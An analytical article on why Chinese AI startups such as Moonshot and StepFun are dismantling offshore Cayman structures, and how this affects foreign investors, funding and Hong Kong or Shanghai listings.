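The most likely explanation is that regulators had already begun to discourage offshore parents for the reasons they gave, and Manus made them act more strictly and quickly, particularly with AI companies. That would account for both the requests in 2025 and the stricter approach from January.

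The NDRC has been accused of pressing technology companies to turn down foreign money. Its spokesman Li Chao said it had never required them to do so, Deng reported in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* for the South China Morning Post. His denial is compatible with the technology-control view, because a government can welcome foreign shareholders and still want to approve any sale of a company.

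### What registration adds

A Chinese parent company helps Beijing keep technology in China only if it gives the authorities some power that they lack over a Cayman parent. Most of the relevant powers do not depend on where the parent is registered.

| Power | Does it need a Chinese parent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of foreign investment | No | Buyers may not file, and orders are hard to enforce once people and assets have left |
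| Technology export controls | No, they apply when listed technology leaves China | The catalogue has gaps, and the rules cannot reverse a sale |
| Data law | No, it covers data handled in China | It cannot reverse a sale |
| Limits on founders' travel | No | They work only on people who are in China |
| Outbound investment rules | No, they cover Chinese investors' interests abroad | Much of the detail is still missing |
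| Filings about new shareholders of the parent | Yes | They do not stop staff or know-how from leaving |
| Foreign ownership limits on the parent itself | Yes | No limit names AI models |

The export rules apply to technologies listed in the catalogue, wherever the exporting company's parent is registered. A Beijing company sending the code for training its next model to a laboratory in California would need permission if that technology were listed, even if its parent were in the Cayman Islands. Having a Chinese parent would not bring unlisted technology under these rules. Morgan Lewis' reading of the catalogue suggests that language models were not listed when Meta bought Manus. A new entry for AI models would cover them without requiring anyone to exchange shares or pay tax on dismantling an offshore holding company.

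Data law similarly requires a company that collects sensitive information in China to follow Chinese rules before sending it abroad, even to its own parent company. Chambers lists data transfer among the subjects the commerce ministry said it would assess in the Manus case, although no authority has announced a violation.

Xiao and Ji had moved their company to Singapore, and the reported travel restrictions could affect them only because they were in China. Chinese authorities could impose such restrictions at any time on founders who live in Beijing and have most of their staff there.

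StepFun, Moonshot and DeepRoute.ai also have their main businesses in China, so Beijing already had a great deal of power over them when their parents were offshore. By Morgan Lewis' reasoning, a security review order against a buyer of any of them would be easier to enforce than the one against Meta. Most companies that need a CSRC filing also have their main businesses in China. A startup that has moved everything to Singapore is harder to control, but it may no longer count as Chinese under the filing rules, in which case the CSRC cannot make it move its parent back.

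A Chinese parent company is still of some use to the authorities. It gives them early notice of a sale, which is much easier to prevent than to reverse. Separating Manus's systems from Meta's, for example, took months. A Chinese parent also slows a company's move abroad. Manus already had a Singapore company when it moved its people there, whereas a company with a Chinese parent would first have to set up an offshore structure and persuade its shareholders to exchange their shares.

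But registering a company in China does little to keep its staff there. An engineer can resign from a joint-stock company in Shanghai and join Meta in Singapore as easily as from a WFOE. Founders who expect trouble can also register and hire abroad from the start. Trivium China warns that if Beijing is too hard on companies that move, it may encourage founders to start them outside China, but that if it does nothing, more important companies such as DeepSeek might follow Manus. Requiring companies to have a Chinese parent may well lead more founders to start abroad.

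Moonshot further complicates the argument because it releases the weights of its models, the numbers that result from training, so anyone can download and run them. If Beijing mainly wanted to keep finished models in China, it would start by stopping these releases. A defender of the control view can answer that a buyer of Moonshot would also get the researchers, the training methods and data, and whatever the company develops next. This is a good answer, and it fits Manus, where Meta wanted the team as well as the product. But it implies that the assets most worth protecting are largely what the researchers know, and the parent company's place of registration has the least effect on that.

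### The probe of DeepSeek and Moonshot

Sensitive material can leave China without a sale. On 10 September, the American AI company Anthropic published a report on misuse of its Claude models by seven Chinese AI developers. The company alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had routed live conversations with their customers, some containing sensitive information, through Claude and used its answers as training data.

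China's internet regulator then opened an investigation, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. It sent officials to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices to interview executives and staff. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, citing the same report, says Beijing feared that military, police and corporate information might have reached the United States.

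DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou and has no known offshore parent, but Moonshot apparently still had its Cayman company, which it was only deactivating in November. The regulator could nevertheless send officials to both, because their offices and staff were in China and the suspected breach concerned data handled there.

The alleged leak would not have required a foreign shareholder either. If the allegation is true, customers' questions went abroad through an ordinary connection to a foreign AI service, which a company with an entirely Chinese ownership chain can also use. Shareholder filings would not have revealed it. The case does show how seriously Beijing takes the loss of AI-related data to the United States, as supporters of the control view could point out, but the regulator acted on that concern through data law.

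The investigation could still affect Moonshot's restructuring indirectly, by delaying the listing that the restructuring is meant to make possible. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that Moonshot was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027 and that the investigation's effect on the timetable was unclear.

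## The foreign investors' objection and the answers to it

Dollar funds bear much of the cost of unwinding, whatever Beijing's reasons for it. They bought shares in a Cayman company on terms they knew, and now have to exchange them for shares in a Chinese company or exit the investment. A lawyer who advises companies on unwinding told the Financial Times that these funds had based their investment processes, governance expectations and exit plans on the predictability of offshore structures.

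The lawyer expected global generalist funds, such as venture firms backed by American university endowments, to have to adjust the most. This is probably because firms specialising in China, such as IDG and HSG, run renminbi funds as well as dollar funds and can keep a stake through the renminbi ones. According to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*, much of the venture money behind Chinese technology over two decades came from American pensions and endowments.

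Funds also worry about getting their money out. Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities and Futures Professional Association told Reuters, in a story carried by Khaleej Times, that unwinding could leave foreign investors less free to adjust or sell their stakes, because China controls money leaving mainland companies and a 12-month lock-up stops early investors from selling after a listing. *When listing is not an option* (2026), by the offshore law firm Walkers, adds that venture funds were already finding it harder to exit because fewer Chinese companies were listing in the United States. Walkers recommends offshore legal processes as another way out. The firm has an interest in recommending them, but a fund loses most of these options once the Cayman company closes.

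### Rights before and after

China's current Company Law, in force since July 2024, allows several of the rights that dollar funds are used to, but makes redemption much harder.

| Right | In a Cayman company | In a Chinese joint-stock company |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ahead of other shareholders | The articles can set any order | The company can issue shares with priority over profits and over what remains in a liquidation |
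| Extra votes | The articles can provide for them | The company can issue shares with extra votes, but only before it goes public |
| Redemption | The company can pay out of capital if it can still meet its debts | The company normally has to reduce its capital first |
| Drag-along (an agreed majority can force the others to join in selling the company) | Usually in the articles, which bind every shareholder | Usually in a contract between the shareholders |
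| Sale before a listing | The company changes its register abroad | Chinese tax and exchange rules apply, and the articles may add restrictions |
| Sale after a listing | After a contractual lock-up, often six months | After one year, by law |

Priority in a liquidation gives investors limited protection, because startups are more often sold than liquidated and Chinese law does not treat the sale of a company as a liquidation. To be paid first in a sale, investors need a separate contract in which the shareholders agree to divide the price that way. A Cayman company can instead write in its articles that a sale counts as a liquidation.

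Drag-along rights have a similar weakness. If one shareholder refuses to sell, the others may have to sue for breach of contract while the buyer waits. A foreign buyer of a Chinese AI company would also have to pass security review, so drag-along rights may be of little use in the sales where a dollar fund would most want them.

The two legal systems differ most on redemption. A Chinese company may buy back its own shares only for the reasons listed in Article 162 of the Company Law, and only one of these, a reduction of capital, fits a startup that has missed its listing deadline. The reduction needs two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting. Creditors can then demand payment or security within 30 days of being notified, or within 45 days of the public announcement if they receive no notice. Under 2019 guidance from the Supreme People's Court, judges reject an investor's redemption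 claim against a company that has not completed the reduction. A founder with more than a third of the votes can therefore block a repayment that the company promised. Investors in mainland startups often ask founders to guarantee the buyback personally, though few founders could pay for it.

Investors probably lose less money than it seems, because a startup that has spent its capital on computing power can't redeem many shares whether its parent company is offshore or on the mainland. But a doubtful legal claim gives a fund less leverage than a strong one to demand a better price or a board seat. Some investors accept this weaker position, as those in Kling did when they agreed to a redemption right against a mainland company.

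Most of these differences also end when a company lists. The Hong Kong exchange requires early investors to give up their special rights by then, and preferred shares in a Cayman company convert into ordinary ones. The rights in the first four rows of the table mainly protect investors before a listing, or if the company never lists.

### Selling after a listing

How was right about the lock-up. Under Article 160 of the Company Law, shares issued before the public offering cannot be sold until a year after trading begins, whether they belong to the founder or a small early investor. Hong Kong's listing rules mainly restrict controlling shareholders, who cannot sell for six months and cannot give up control for another six. Other early investors in a Cayman company usually promise the underwriters not to sell for a period, often six months. Unwinding can therefore delay a fund's exit by about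 half a year.

The first two Chinese model developers to list show how much an extra six months of lock-up can matter to investors. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as a mainland joint-stock company, and MiniMax listed the same month as a Cayman company. Zhipu's shares rose 2,000% in less than six months and then fell more than 85% from their June peak, according to The Business Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its early investors can't sell until January 2027. Under a six-month lock-up, they could have sold from early July, much closer to the peak. Even after the fall, the shares could still have been worth up to about three times their starting price. MiniMax's shares fell below their issue price in November, some months after a six-month lock-up would have ended.

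The force of How's other complaint, about exchange controls, depends on how a fund holds its shares. A fund that owns them directly from abroad converts them into H-shares and sells them in Hong Kong, where the buyer pays in Hong Kong dollars. No money leaves the mainland, so the controls hardly matter.

A fund is worse off if it invests through its own company inside China, one of the options Moonshot reportedly offered in August. That company would be a domestic shareholder, so if it sold H-shares, the central bank's notice on listing proceeds would in principle require it to bring the money back to the mainland. The fund would then have to take the money out again, most likely as a dividend after Chinese tax.

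If there is no listing, the controls matter in both cases. A mainland buyer will usually pay in renminbi, and a bank will want proof that the seller has settled its tax before it sends the money abroad. Foreign companies in China do this routinely, but it is an extra step for a dollar fund.

### What the defenders of unwinding answer

One answer is that foreign investors do not have to leave. Bloomberg's sources, cited in CnTechPost, said in May that Moonshot's planned joint venture would allow it to keep its access to dollar funds for now. The commentary carried by ifeng in November likewise says the restructuring changes how foreign capital reaches the company without cutting it off. StepFun already has at least one shareholder from outside the mainland. The Standard reported that the Hong Kong Investment Corporation, a fund owned by the Hong Kong government, had appeared on its shareholder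 list. China's investment rules generally treat Hong Kong investors as foreign.

This shows that a Chinese parent can have foreign shareholders if its licences allow them. An American endowment might still be less welcome than the Hong Kong government, or might not accept the terms. The ifeng commentary itself lists the old investors' future exit as an unresolved problem.

Kenny Ng of China Everbright Securities International gave Reuters a second answer, that the tighter control should protect investors in the long run. Direct shareholders gain a claim on the company that employs the engineers, and those who have held at least 3% of a joint-stock company for 180 days can ask to inspect its account books. In a Cayman structure, a fund's information rights are against the parent and reach the operating company only through the parent's subsidiaries and contracts. But many dollar funds had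 negotiated monthly accounts and board seats, so their gain is modest.

The third answer is that a VIE never gave foreign investors ownership of the business, only control through contracts that could fail. The best-known case is Alipay, Alibaba's payments business. In 2011 Yahoo, then a large shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that Alipay had passed to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma said Chinese licensing rules had made the transfer necessary. Later that year, Yahoo and SoftBank, another large shareholder, negotiated a settlement that gave Alibaba a share of the proceeds from any future Alipay listing or sale but did not return the business to Alibaba.

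This answer is strong for investors in a VIE, because unwinding gives them registered ownership, even if their shares carry weaker terms, in place of a contractual claim that may be unenforceable. The answer fails for investors in a startup whose offshore parent owned everything through subsidiaries, because they already had real, if indirect, ownership.

### Who financed Moonshot and StepFun

Yang and Osawa warned in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that the CSRC's stance could make it harder for startups to raise money from overseas investors. Moonshot's fundraising seems at first to contradict this warning. In early spring it was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. By early October it had closed its last private round at about $50 billion, and it had been dismantling its offshore structure for most of that time.

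| 2026 | Valuation | Money | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | About $18 billion | Up to $1 billion sought | None |
| May | Above $20 billion | $2 billion | Meituan's investment arm, China Mobile, CITIC Private Equity, Beijing AI Industry Fund |
| July | $35 billion | $3.5 billion | National AI Industry Investment Fund |
| By early October | About $50 billion | Not reported | None |

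The forecast was about foreign money, however, and every new investor in the table is Chinese. Meituan's investment arm, Dragon Ball, led the May round with more than $200 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Yicai Global (2026) found the Beijing fund and China Mobile on the shareholder list that month. The state's national AI fund was reportedly among the lead investors in July, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO*. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot hoped to finish unwinding by the end of July and that this would clear the way for "domestic fundraising" (*China's Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value*, The Business Times, 2026).

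These investors supplied only part of the money. Meituan contributed perhaps a tenth of the May round, and nobody has published a full breakdown of any of the three rounds. Existing dollar funds may have put in more without attracting attention. A Chinese investor's money also doesn't necessarily come from the mainland. Meituan, for example, is a Cayman company listed in Hong Kong and can have dollars abroad.

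Some foreign investors were at least interested. In August an overseas institution and a family office asked about an allocation, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI opens pre-IPO funding round for US$50b valuation*. Moonshot required institutions seeking to be listed directly on its shareholder register to manage more than $500 million. This requirement would keep out small investors of any nationality, and a company short of money would be unlikely to impose it. The article does not say whether the overseas institution invested.

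In early July, ifeng reported, China's company register showed that Moonshot's mainland company had added a fund linked to the national social security fund and a Shenzhen fund called Hexie Growth III. Hexie is IDG's family of renminbi funds, and IDG's dollar fund was already a Moonshot backer. 财经网's *月之暗面增资至约1437万* (2026) named Hexie, Yang Zhilin and Zhou Xinyu as three shareholders as of October. This would be consistent with IDG moving its position onshore while the endowments behind its dollar fund stayed outside, but it could equally be a new investment beside the old one.

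The register also shows the mainland company's capital growing from 1 million yuan to about 1.5 million in early July and 2.2 million before late September. On 22 September it rose 417% to about 11.6 million, according to 界面新闻's *月之暗面增资至约1158万元，增幅约417%* (2026), and by 10 October it had reached 14.4 million. The September jump may have come mostly from converting reserves into shares, which would leave everyone's percentage unchanged. If outside shareholders subscribed for the October increase, they received about 19% of the company, worth nearly $10 billion at Moonshot's latest valuation. That is almost three times the whole July round, so some of them were probably shareholders moving over from the Cayman company. The register summaries do not show how many were foreign.

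The success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and the company's revenue growth also offer a simpler explanation for its higher valuation than investors' indifference to its structure. Moonshot released K3 on 17 July, and it came close to the best American models. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* credits the model's success for the round, which originally aimed to raise $1 billion to $2 billion. The Straits Times reported that annual recurring revenue, a yearly figure projected from current sales, rose from $200 million in April to $1 billion by October, which put the valuation at about 90 times revenue in spring and 50 times in October. Investors may have applied a discount for the weaker rights in a Chinese company, but revenue growth on that scale would have hidden it.

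StepFun is a similar case. Its $2.5 billion round in May was five times what it had been expected to raise in its listing. The investors included the phone manufacturer Huaqin, the image-sensor maker OmniVision and the telecoms group ZTE, all Chinese companies with a commercial use for StepFun's models. Caixin lists the private equity arm of the state insurer China Life among StepFun's earlier backers.

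The prediction that funding would run out was wrong for Moonshot and StepFun, which raised plenty from Chinese companies and state funds. The narrower prediction about overseas investors is still open, though the list of named investors supports it more than it contradicts it. Both companies are also among the startups that Chinese investors most want to own. A less popular startup without state backers might struggle to replace its dollar funds, and its failure to raise money would get far less coverage.

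### DeepSeek's terms

DeepSeek, which has no known offshore parent, shows that a Chinese company can set strict terms when investor demand is strong. In June it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Investors had to invest through a limited partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rather than directly in DeepSeek. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years, according to The Information, as summarised in The Standard's *China’s DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*.

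Only the National AI Industry Investment Fund invested directly, kept its votes and accepted no lock-up, although it supplied just 1 billion yuan, about 2% of the total, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round*.

In November DeepSeek raised another 100 billion yuan or slightly more, again through a partnership that Liang controls. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* lists 31 outside partners, led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and puts Liang's stake at about 67%. IDG is among the partners, which suggests a firm known for its dollar funds can accept these conditions, at least when investing through a mainland vehicle.

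A fund that normally has to return its investors' money within about ten years would find a five-year lock-up hard to accept. But Chinese company law did not impose these terms. Liang had unusual bargaining power and could have asked for much the same terms through a Cayman company with non-voting shares. According to a Fortune article summarised by China Money Network (2026), DeepSeek raised money largely to keep researchers whom rivals were trying to hire, since a market price made its stock options more attractive. The state fund's better treatment is more worrying for foreigners because it shows that a small state investor can get votes that much larger commercial investors cannot, though one company's deal is weak evidence of a general practice.

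### American money and two other sets of rules

American funds might have stayed out of these rounds even if every startup had kept its Cayman parent. US rules that took effect in 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies. An offshore parent offers little protection from these rules, since the US Treasury looked into Benchmark's investment in Manus even though Manus had a parent outside the mainland.

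In April 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources, China's NDRC and other agencies told several private technology firms, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse money of American origin unless the government explicitly approved it. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no Chinese official had confirmed the report, and the NDRC's spokesman later denied that the agency had ever required companies to turn down foreign money.

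Both restrictions depend on where the investor's money comes from and what the startup does, so unwinding the offshore structure does not change whether they apply. Morgan Lewis says that for startups moving out of China, too, restructuring can shift the regulatory risk between the two countries without ending it, and can leave a company exposed in both. The April instruction may also affect more than American venture firms. The reports do not say how the agencies define "American origin," but if the term covers money from American endowments in dollar funds run from Beijing or Hong Kong, the instruction would affect many of the funds that have financed Chinese startups for years.

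All three pressures fell on AI startups at about the same time, so the lack of new American names in Moonshot's and StepFun's rounds is weak evidence about the effect of unwinding alone. Investors from Singapore, the Gulf or Europe would be a better test, because neither country's restrictions on American money apply to them unless they manage money for Americans. Reports of the 2026 rounds name none of them as a new shareholder in either company. Restaurant and consumer companies would be another useful comparison, because the US rules do not cover those industries. If American funds also stopped investing in those companies after they unwound, the change in structure would be a more likely reason for the lack of new American investors in the AI rounds.

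## The companies' calculation: whether Chinese registration secures a listing

In spring 2026 the founder of a startup with a Cayman parent had four options: keep the parent and persuade the CSRC that it was necessary, move the company's registration to China and list in Hong Kong, list in Shanghai, or stay private. Moving the registration meant a tax bill, months of negotiation with investors and weaker terms for the dollar funds, so it made sense mainly if it made a listing more likely.

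### What each option cost

Keeping the Cayman company cost little at first but slowed approval. By Caixin's averages, companies with a VIE structure waited 475 days for CSRC approval, while the fastest group, presumably H-share companies, waited 190. The difference is about nine and a half months, and unwinding takes six to twelve. A company that finished unwinding before it applied would have saved little or no time on average. Unwinding made more sense if the company could apply at the same time, or if it feared that the CSRC would never approve a Cayman parent.

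On 1 April King & Wood Mallesons, a large Chinese law firm, advised AI companies not to rush to dismantle red-chip structures because of market sentiment, according to Caixin. It said they should first consider whether the structure suited the places where they did business, their plans abroad and how they hoped to raise money. They should also weigh data flows, technology exports and national security, the firm said.

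This was reasonable advice two weeks after the CSRC had denied imposing a blanket ban, but it proved to be poor advice for young companies. Most red-chip applicants who argued that their structure was necessary failed, and in November the CSRC closed that route to companies set up after the 2023 filing rules. A startup founded in 2024 that had waited since April would have lost more than seven months. The advice is more useful to an older company such as DeepRoute.ai, which can still make the argument. Moving quickly has had no visible benefit either, since neither StepFun, which moved first, nor Moonshot had listed by early December.

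Most startups would still have to unwind their offshore holding companies to list in Shanghai, because the thresholds for red-chip companies there are so high. Shanghai also suits dollar funds less well than Hong Kong, since they would be selling their shares for renminbi.

A company that stays private does not have to file with the CSRC and can keep its Cayman parent, subject to the outbound investment rules. But its investors may not be willing to wait for an exit. Industry analysis in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek與月之暗面擬2027年港股IPO 融資規模與估值持續攀升* (2026) contrasts Moonshot, whose backers clearly want an exit after many funding rounds, with DeepSeek, which can rely on its founder's hedge fund for money. The analysis adds that even DeepSeek could run short if its computing spending keeps growing exponentially.

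### Why the developers want public money soon

Model developers pay for chips and researchers long before they know whether their models will sell. DeepSeek wants new capital for computing infrastructure, model development and staff, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026). In late 2025 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said the company held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to list. By July 2026 Moonshot was telling investors that it might list within six months, according to a report carried by ChinaTechNews.com.

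Private investors were still investing in the meantime. Moonshot's May and July rounds brought in about $5.5 billion, slightly more than the $5 billion it hopes to raise from the public. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan privately in June, and its second round was even larger. So a shortage of private money doesn't explain the hurry to list, at least for the most popular companies.

Unlike another private round, a listing lets early investors sell and gives employees shares with a market price. That price matters a good deal to DeepSeek, which has recently lost researchers to ByteDance and Xiaomi and whose founder hopes the proceeds will pay for better incentives. A listed company can also sell more shares later without negotiating special rights with each new investor. American rivals have begun to raise far more on the public markets. Anthropic's listing this autumn raised $119.5 billion,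 about 24 times Moonshot's target.

More money may not buy Moonshot all the computing power it needs. Since 19 November, a US rule has limited Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres by requiring licences. Moonshot rents its training capacity and prefers overseas providers, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If the company lost that access entirely, it would expect the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more. The same person thought the next one, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. In that case, investors in an early 2027 listing would have to buy shares before the model came out.

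Chinese registration slightly complicates paying for computing abroad. An H-share company must in principle bring its listing proceeds back to the mainland, so Moonshot might have to send some of the money out again. Paying a foreign supplier is ordinary business, so this is probably more a matter of paperwork than a real obstacle.

### StepFun's state shareholders

StepFun had less reason than Moonshot to keep a Cayman parent. Its backers include Shanghai government funds and an arm of the state insurer China Life. When such a shareholder holds shares in a Cayman company, it is investing state assets abroad, so according to Caixin it needs approval for the outbound investment and must also follow the procedures for handling state assets. It does not need the outbound approval to hold shares in a Shanghai company.

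The same shareholders also weakened any case for an exemption. Regulators ask why a company with so much domestic capital needs an offshore parent, and StepFun would have struggled to answer. An H-share listing made it easier to trace the company's owners and show who controlled it. StepFun still had to satisfy venture investors such as Qiming and 5Y Capital, but much of its money had come from institutions that preferred a mainland parent anyway.

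Unlike StepFun, Moonshot started with $2.2 billion invested offshore, but it became more like StepFun when it took money from China Mobile and the national AI fund in May and July. *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026) cites an August Financial Times report that Moonshot was bringing in state-linked investors and changing its structure in the hope of winning approval for a Hong Kong listing. State money gave StepFun a reason to move onshore, whereas Moonshot's founders apparently sought state money partly because they wanted to list. Each new state shareholder then made Moonshot's Cayman company more awkward to keep.

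### Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek

Two rivals had already listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Zhipu as a mainland joint-stock company and MiniMax with a Cayman parent, so both routes were open about two months before the CSRC's March statement. The CSRC may already have begun to treat the two routes differently by then. A company needs CSRC approval before it lists, so MiniMax must have received its approval by early January at the latest. Its listing is better evidence of what the regulator accepted in late 2025 than of what it would have accepted in February.

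Caixin calls MiniMax a VIE, but the company had ended its contractual arrangement in June 2025. It shows that a Cayman parent was acceptable, and says less about control by contract. (Manycore, which the CSRC cleared in February, is the better example for VIEs.)

DeepSeek has chosen a third route. It has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, and hoped to begin the process in 2026, two people told Reuters. A mainland applicant goes through a period of "tutoring" by its bank before it applies. 聯合新聞網 reported in a headline that DeepSeek would list in Hong Kong, but the article names no exchange for the company, so the Reuters account is probably right.

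DeepSeek has no known offshore parent to unwind, but it still faces a queue to list. The Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing exchanges accepted only six new applications between July and early November, after 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026). Applications usually bunch in June, which exaggerates the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it.

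In early November the CSRC also told investment banks to pause new listings until the market recovered, three people told the Financial Times. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Straits Times' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs*. Mainland shares had just had their worst month in more than a decade, falling 8.5%. Zaobao's *英媒：中国监管机构要求投行暂停推进企业IPO* reports that Chinese authorities have slowed listings in earlier slumps to keep new shares from drawing money away from existing ones. A pause for this purpose would affect DeepSeek as much as any other company, no matter how much of it is Chinese-owned.

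| Company | Parent | Chosen market | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Mainland | Hong Kong | Listed in January |
| MiniMax | Cayman Islands | Hong Kong | Listed in January |
| StepFun | Mainland, probably since spring | Hong Kong | Plans halted |
| Moonshot | Moving from the Cayman Islands to the mainland | Hong Kong, perhaps Shanghai later | Application reported, aiming for early 2027 |
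| DeepSeek | Mainland | Shanghai | Preparing, aiming for early 2027 |

### Moonshot's application

Moonshot submitted a confidential listing application to the Hong Kong exchange at the start of September, according to reports collected in TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). The company declined to comment, which mildly supports the reports because it had denied a similar rumour in August. Reuters and Bloomberg later reported the application from their own sources.

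Moonshot's Cayman company still existed at the time. On 10 September, people familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that Moonshot had not finished dismantling its offshore structure, according to a DoNews summary.

Moonshot's mainland company could apply before the buyback was complete because it had been a joint-stock company since July. Its draft prospectus could describe the remaining steps, and Moonshot could finish the buyback during the months of questions from the exchange and the CSRC. Because the application is confidential, outsiders cannot confirm that the mainland company was the applicant. But the Cayman company would have been an odd choice, since Moonshot had told shareholders in May that it would dismantle that company.

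Applying early saved Moonshot perhaps two or three months, but it carries a risk. If investors disagree over the terms of the exchange, the CSRC can wait, which delays any timetable that depends on both approvals.

In October Moonshot was aiming to list in the first quarter of 2027 and planning early meetings with potential investors, The Straits Times reported. Counted from early September, the average wait of 190 days for an H-share company would end in mid-March, just within that target, while the average of 475 days for a VIE would end in late December 2027. This is the best argument that the move has been worth it for Moonshot, but the averages are from before the slowdown.

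Moonshot may also want a second listing. According to DoNews' summary, one person told the South China Morning Post that Moonshot had raised the idea of a later mainland listing after discussing Hong Kong with investors in July. Another said it would likely list on the STAR Market. The sources gave weak Hong Kong AI shares and a crowded listing queue as possible reasons, and *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) adds Moonshot's need for cash. Zaobao's *月之暗面估值达500亿美元 拟明年初赴港上市* reports that a source told STAR Market Daily the same day that the story was false.

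The anonymous sources contradict each other, and it's hard to say which are right. A mainland listing is at least easier for a company registered in China, which does not have to meet the higher thresholds for red chips. Unwinding its offshore structure therefore gives Moonshot an option it would hardly have had as a Cayman company, though the option is of little use at the moment because mainland exchanges are accepting so few applications.

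A dispute over Moonshot's founding could also delay the listing, wherever the company registers. Recurrent AI, which Yang co-founded earlier, and some of its investors are pursuing him and Moonshot's technology chief in a Hong Kong arbitration. They allege that the two set up Moonshot without authorisation, and their claim could exceed $700 million, according to a Reuters story in 聯合新聞網. Yang has denied wrongdoing and said that he had an agreement with Recurrent's directors. People familiar with the dispute do not expect it to endanger the listing, but they think it could raise doubts about who owns the shares.

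### Slower approvals in a strong year for Hong Kong

The Straits Times reported in November that the CSRC had been slower since September to approve listings by AI, chip and humanoid robot companies, and had scrutinised applications in general more closely as markets weakened. First-time share sales in Hong Kong had nevertheless raised $52.3 billion in 2026 by the time Anthropic listed, second only to the $57.8 billion raised in 2010, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

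Companies raise money only after their listings are approved, and many of those that listed in 2026 had approval before September. A slowdown in approvals in the autumn will therefore show up mostly in the 2027 figures. Nearly 600 applications were pending in Hong Kong at the end of October, most of them from mainland companies. The CSRC approved 131 Hong Kong listings in 2025. At that rate, clearing the queue would take more than four years, although many applicants will give up or let their applications lapse.

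Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, applied confidentially in January for a Hong Kong listing of about $2 billion and expected CSRC approval in the summer, but it was still waiting in November, according to a Bloomberg report in The Standard, *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin may defer HK IPO in 2027* (2026). Baidu denied the market rumours without giving details. Kunlunxin has also been preparing to list on the STAR Market, which suggests that the listing company is registered in mainland China. If so, Chinese registration has not secured quick approval for its Hong Kong listing.

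The reported reasons for the slowdown have little to do with where companies are registered. Shares in the robot maker Unitree rose more than fivefold on their Shanghai debut, then fell 55% from their peak. Regulators responded by using informal guidance to hold back other humanoid robot companies, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters (NDTV, *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality*). The regulators were particularly worried about revenue from projects that local governments had paid for. Steep falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares have given them similar cause for caution about AI developers.

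Moving a company's registration to China removes one reason for the CSRC to refuse a listing but leaves the others in place. The move still helps, because a young red-chip company currently can't get approval at all, while a mainland company may get it after a delay.

### The Chen Jining investigation

StepFun had done what the regulator wanted, but its listing stopped for a different reason. On 24 November China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Communist Party chief of Shanghai, for suspected severe violations of discipline and law. Shortly afterwards StepFun and Infinigence, a Shanghai company that provides computing power to AI developers, halted their plans to list in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in a 4 December Reuters story carried by Business Standard. Neither company responded to questions.

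Chen had made AI central to Shanghai's economic strategy. People in local investment circles called him "the headmaster", because he promoted startups founded by graduates of Tsinghua University, where he had been president. In October 2024 the city's main state investor, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, signed a cooperation agreement with StepFun and later became a shareholder.

The CSRC is now reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including one by the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund. The fund told Reuters that some of the information was inaccurate, but did not elaborate. The authorities have not disclosed the allegations against Chen or said whether they concern technology, and Reuters found no evidence of wrongdoing by the companies.

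Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics called this an unavoidable risk of business in China, because investigators who bring down an official also examine the big projects the official was involved in. State money had made StepFun's move onshore easier and helped it raise $2.5 billion in May. It also made the company depend on the standing of a few politicians, which a founder can't control or easily insure against. Moonshot has taken on state shareholders too, but mostly national and Beijing ones, and no report connects them with Chen.

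The halt is weak evidence about whether Chinese registration helps secure a listing. StepFun would have faced the same review if it had a Cayman parent and the same Shanghai fund among its investors. MiniMax signed a cooperation agreement with the same state investor in October 2024 and kept its Cayman parent. StepFun was at a disadvantage because it came to the market later than MiniMax, which had already listed when the investigation began and so had no application for regulators to hold up.

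We also don't know that StepFun would otherwise have listed on time. It had aimed for the end of 2026, and with five weeks of the year left, Chinese approvals were slow and AI shares were falling. Two of Reuters' sources expected some investment delays in Shanghai to ease once Chen had a successor. StepFun can probably afford to wait a while on the money it raised in May.
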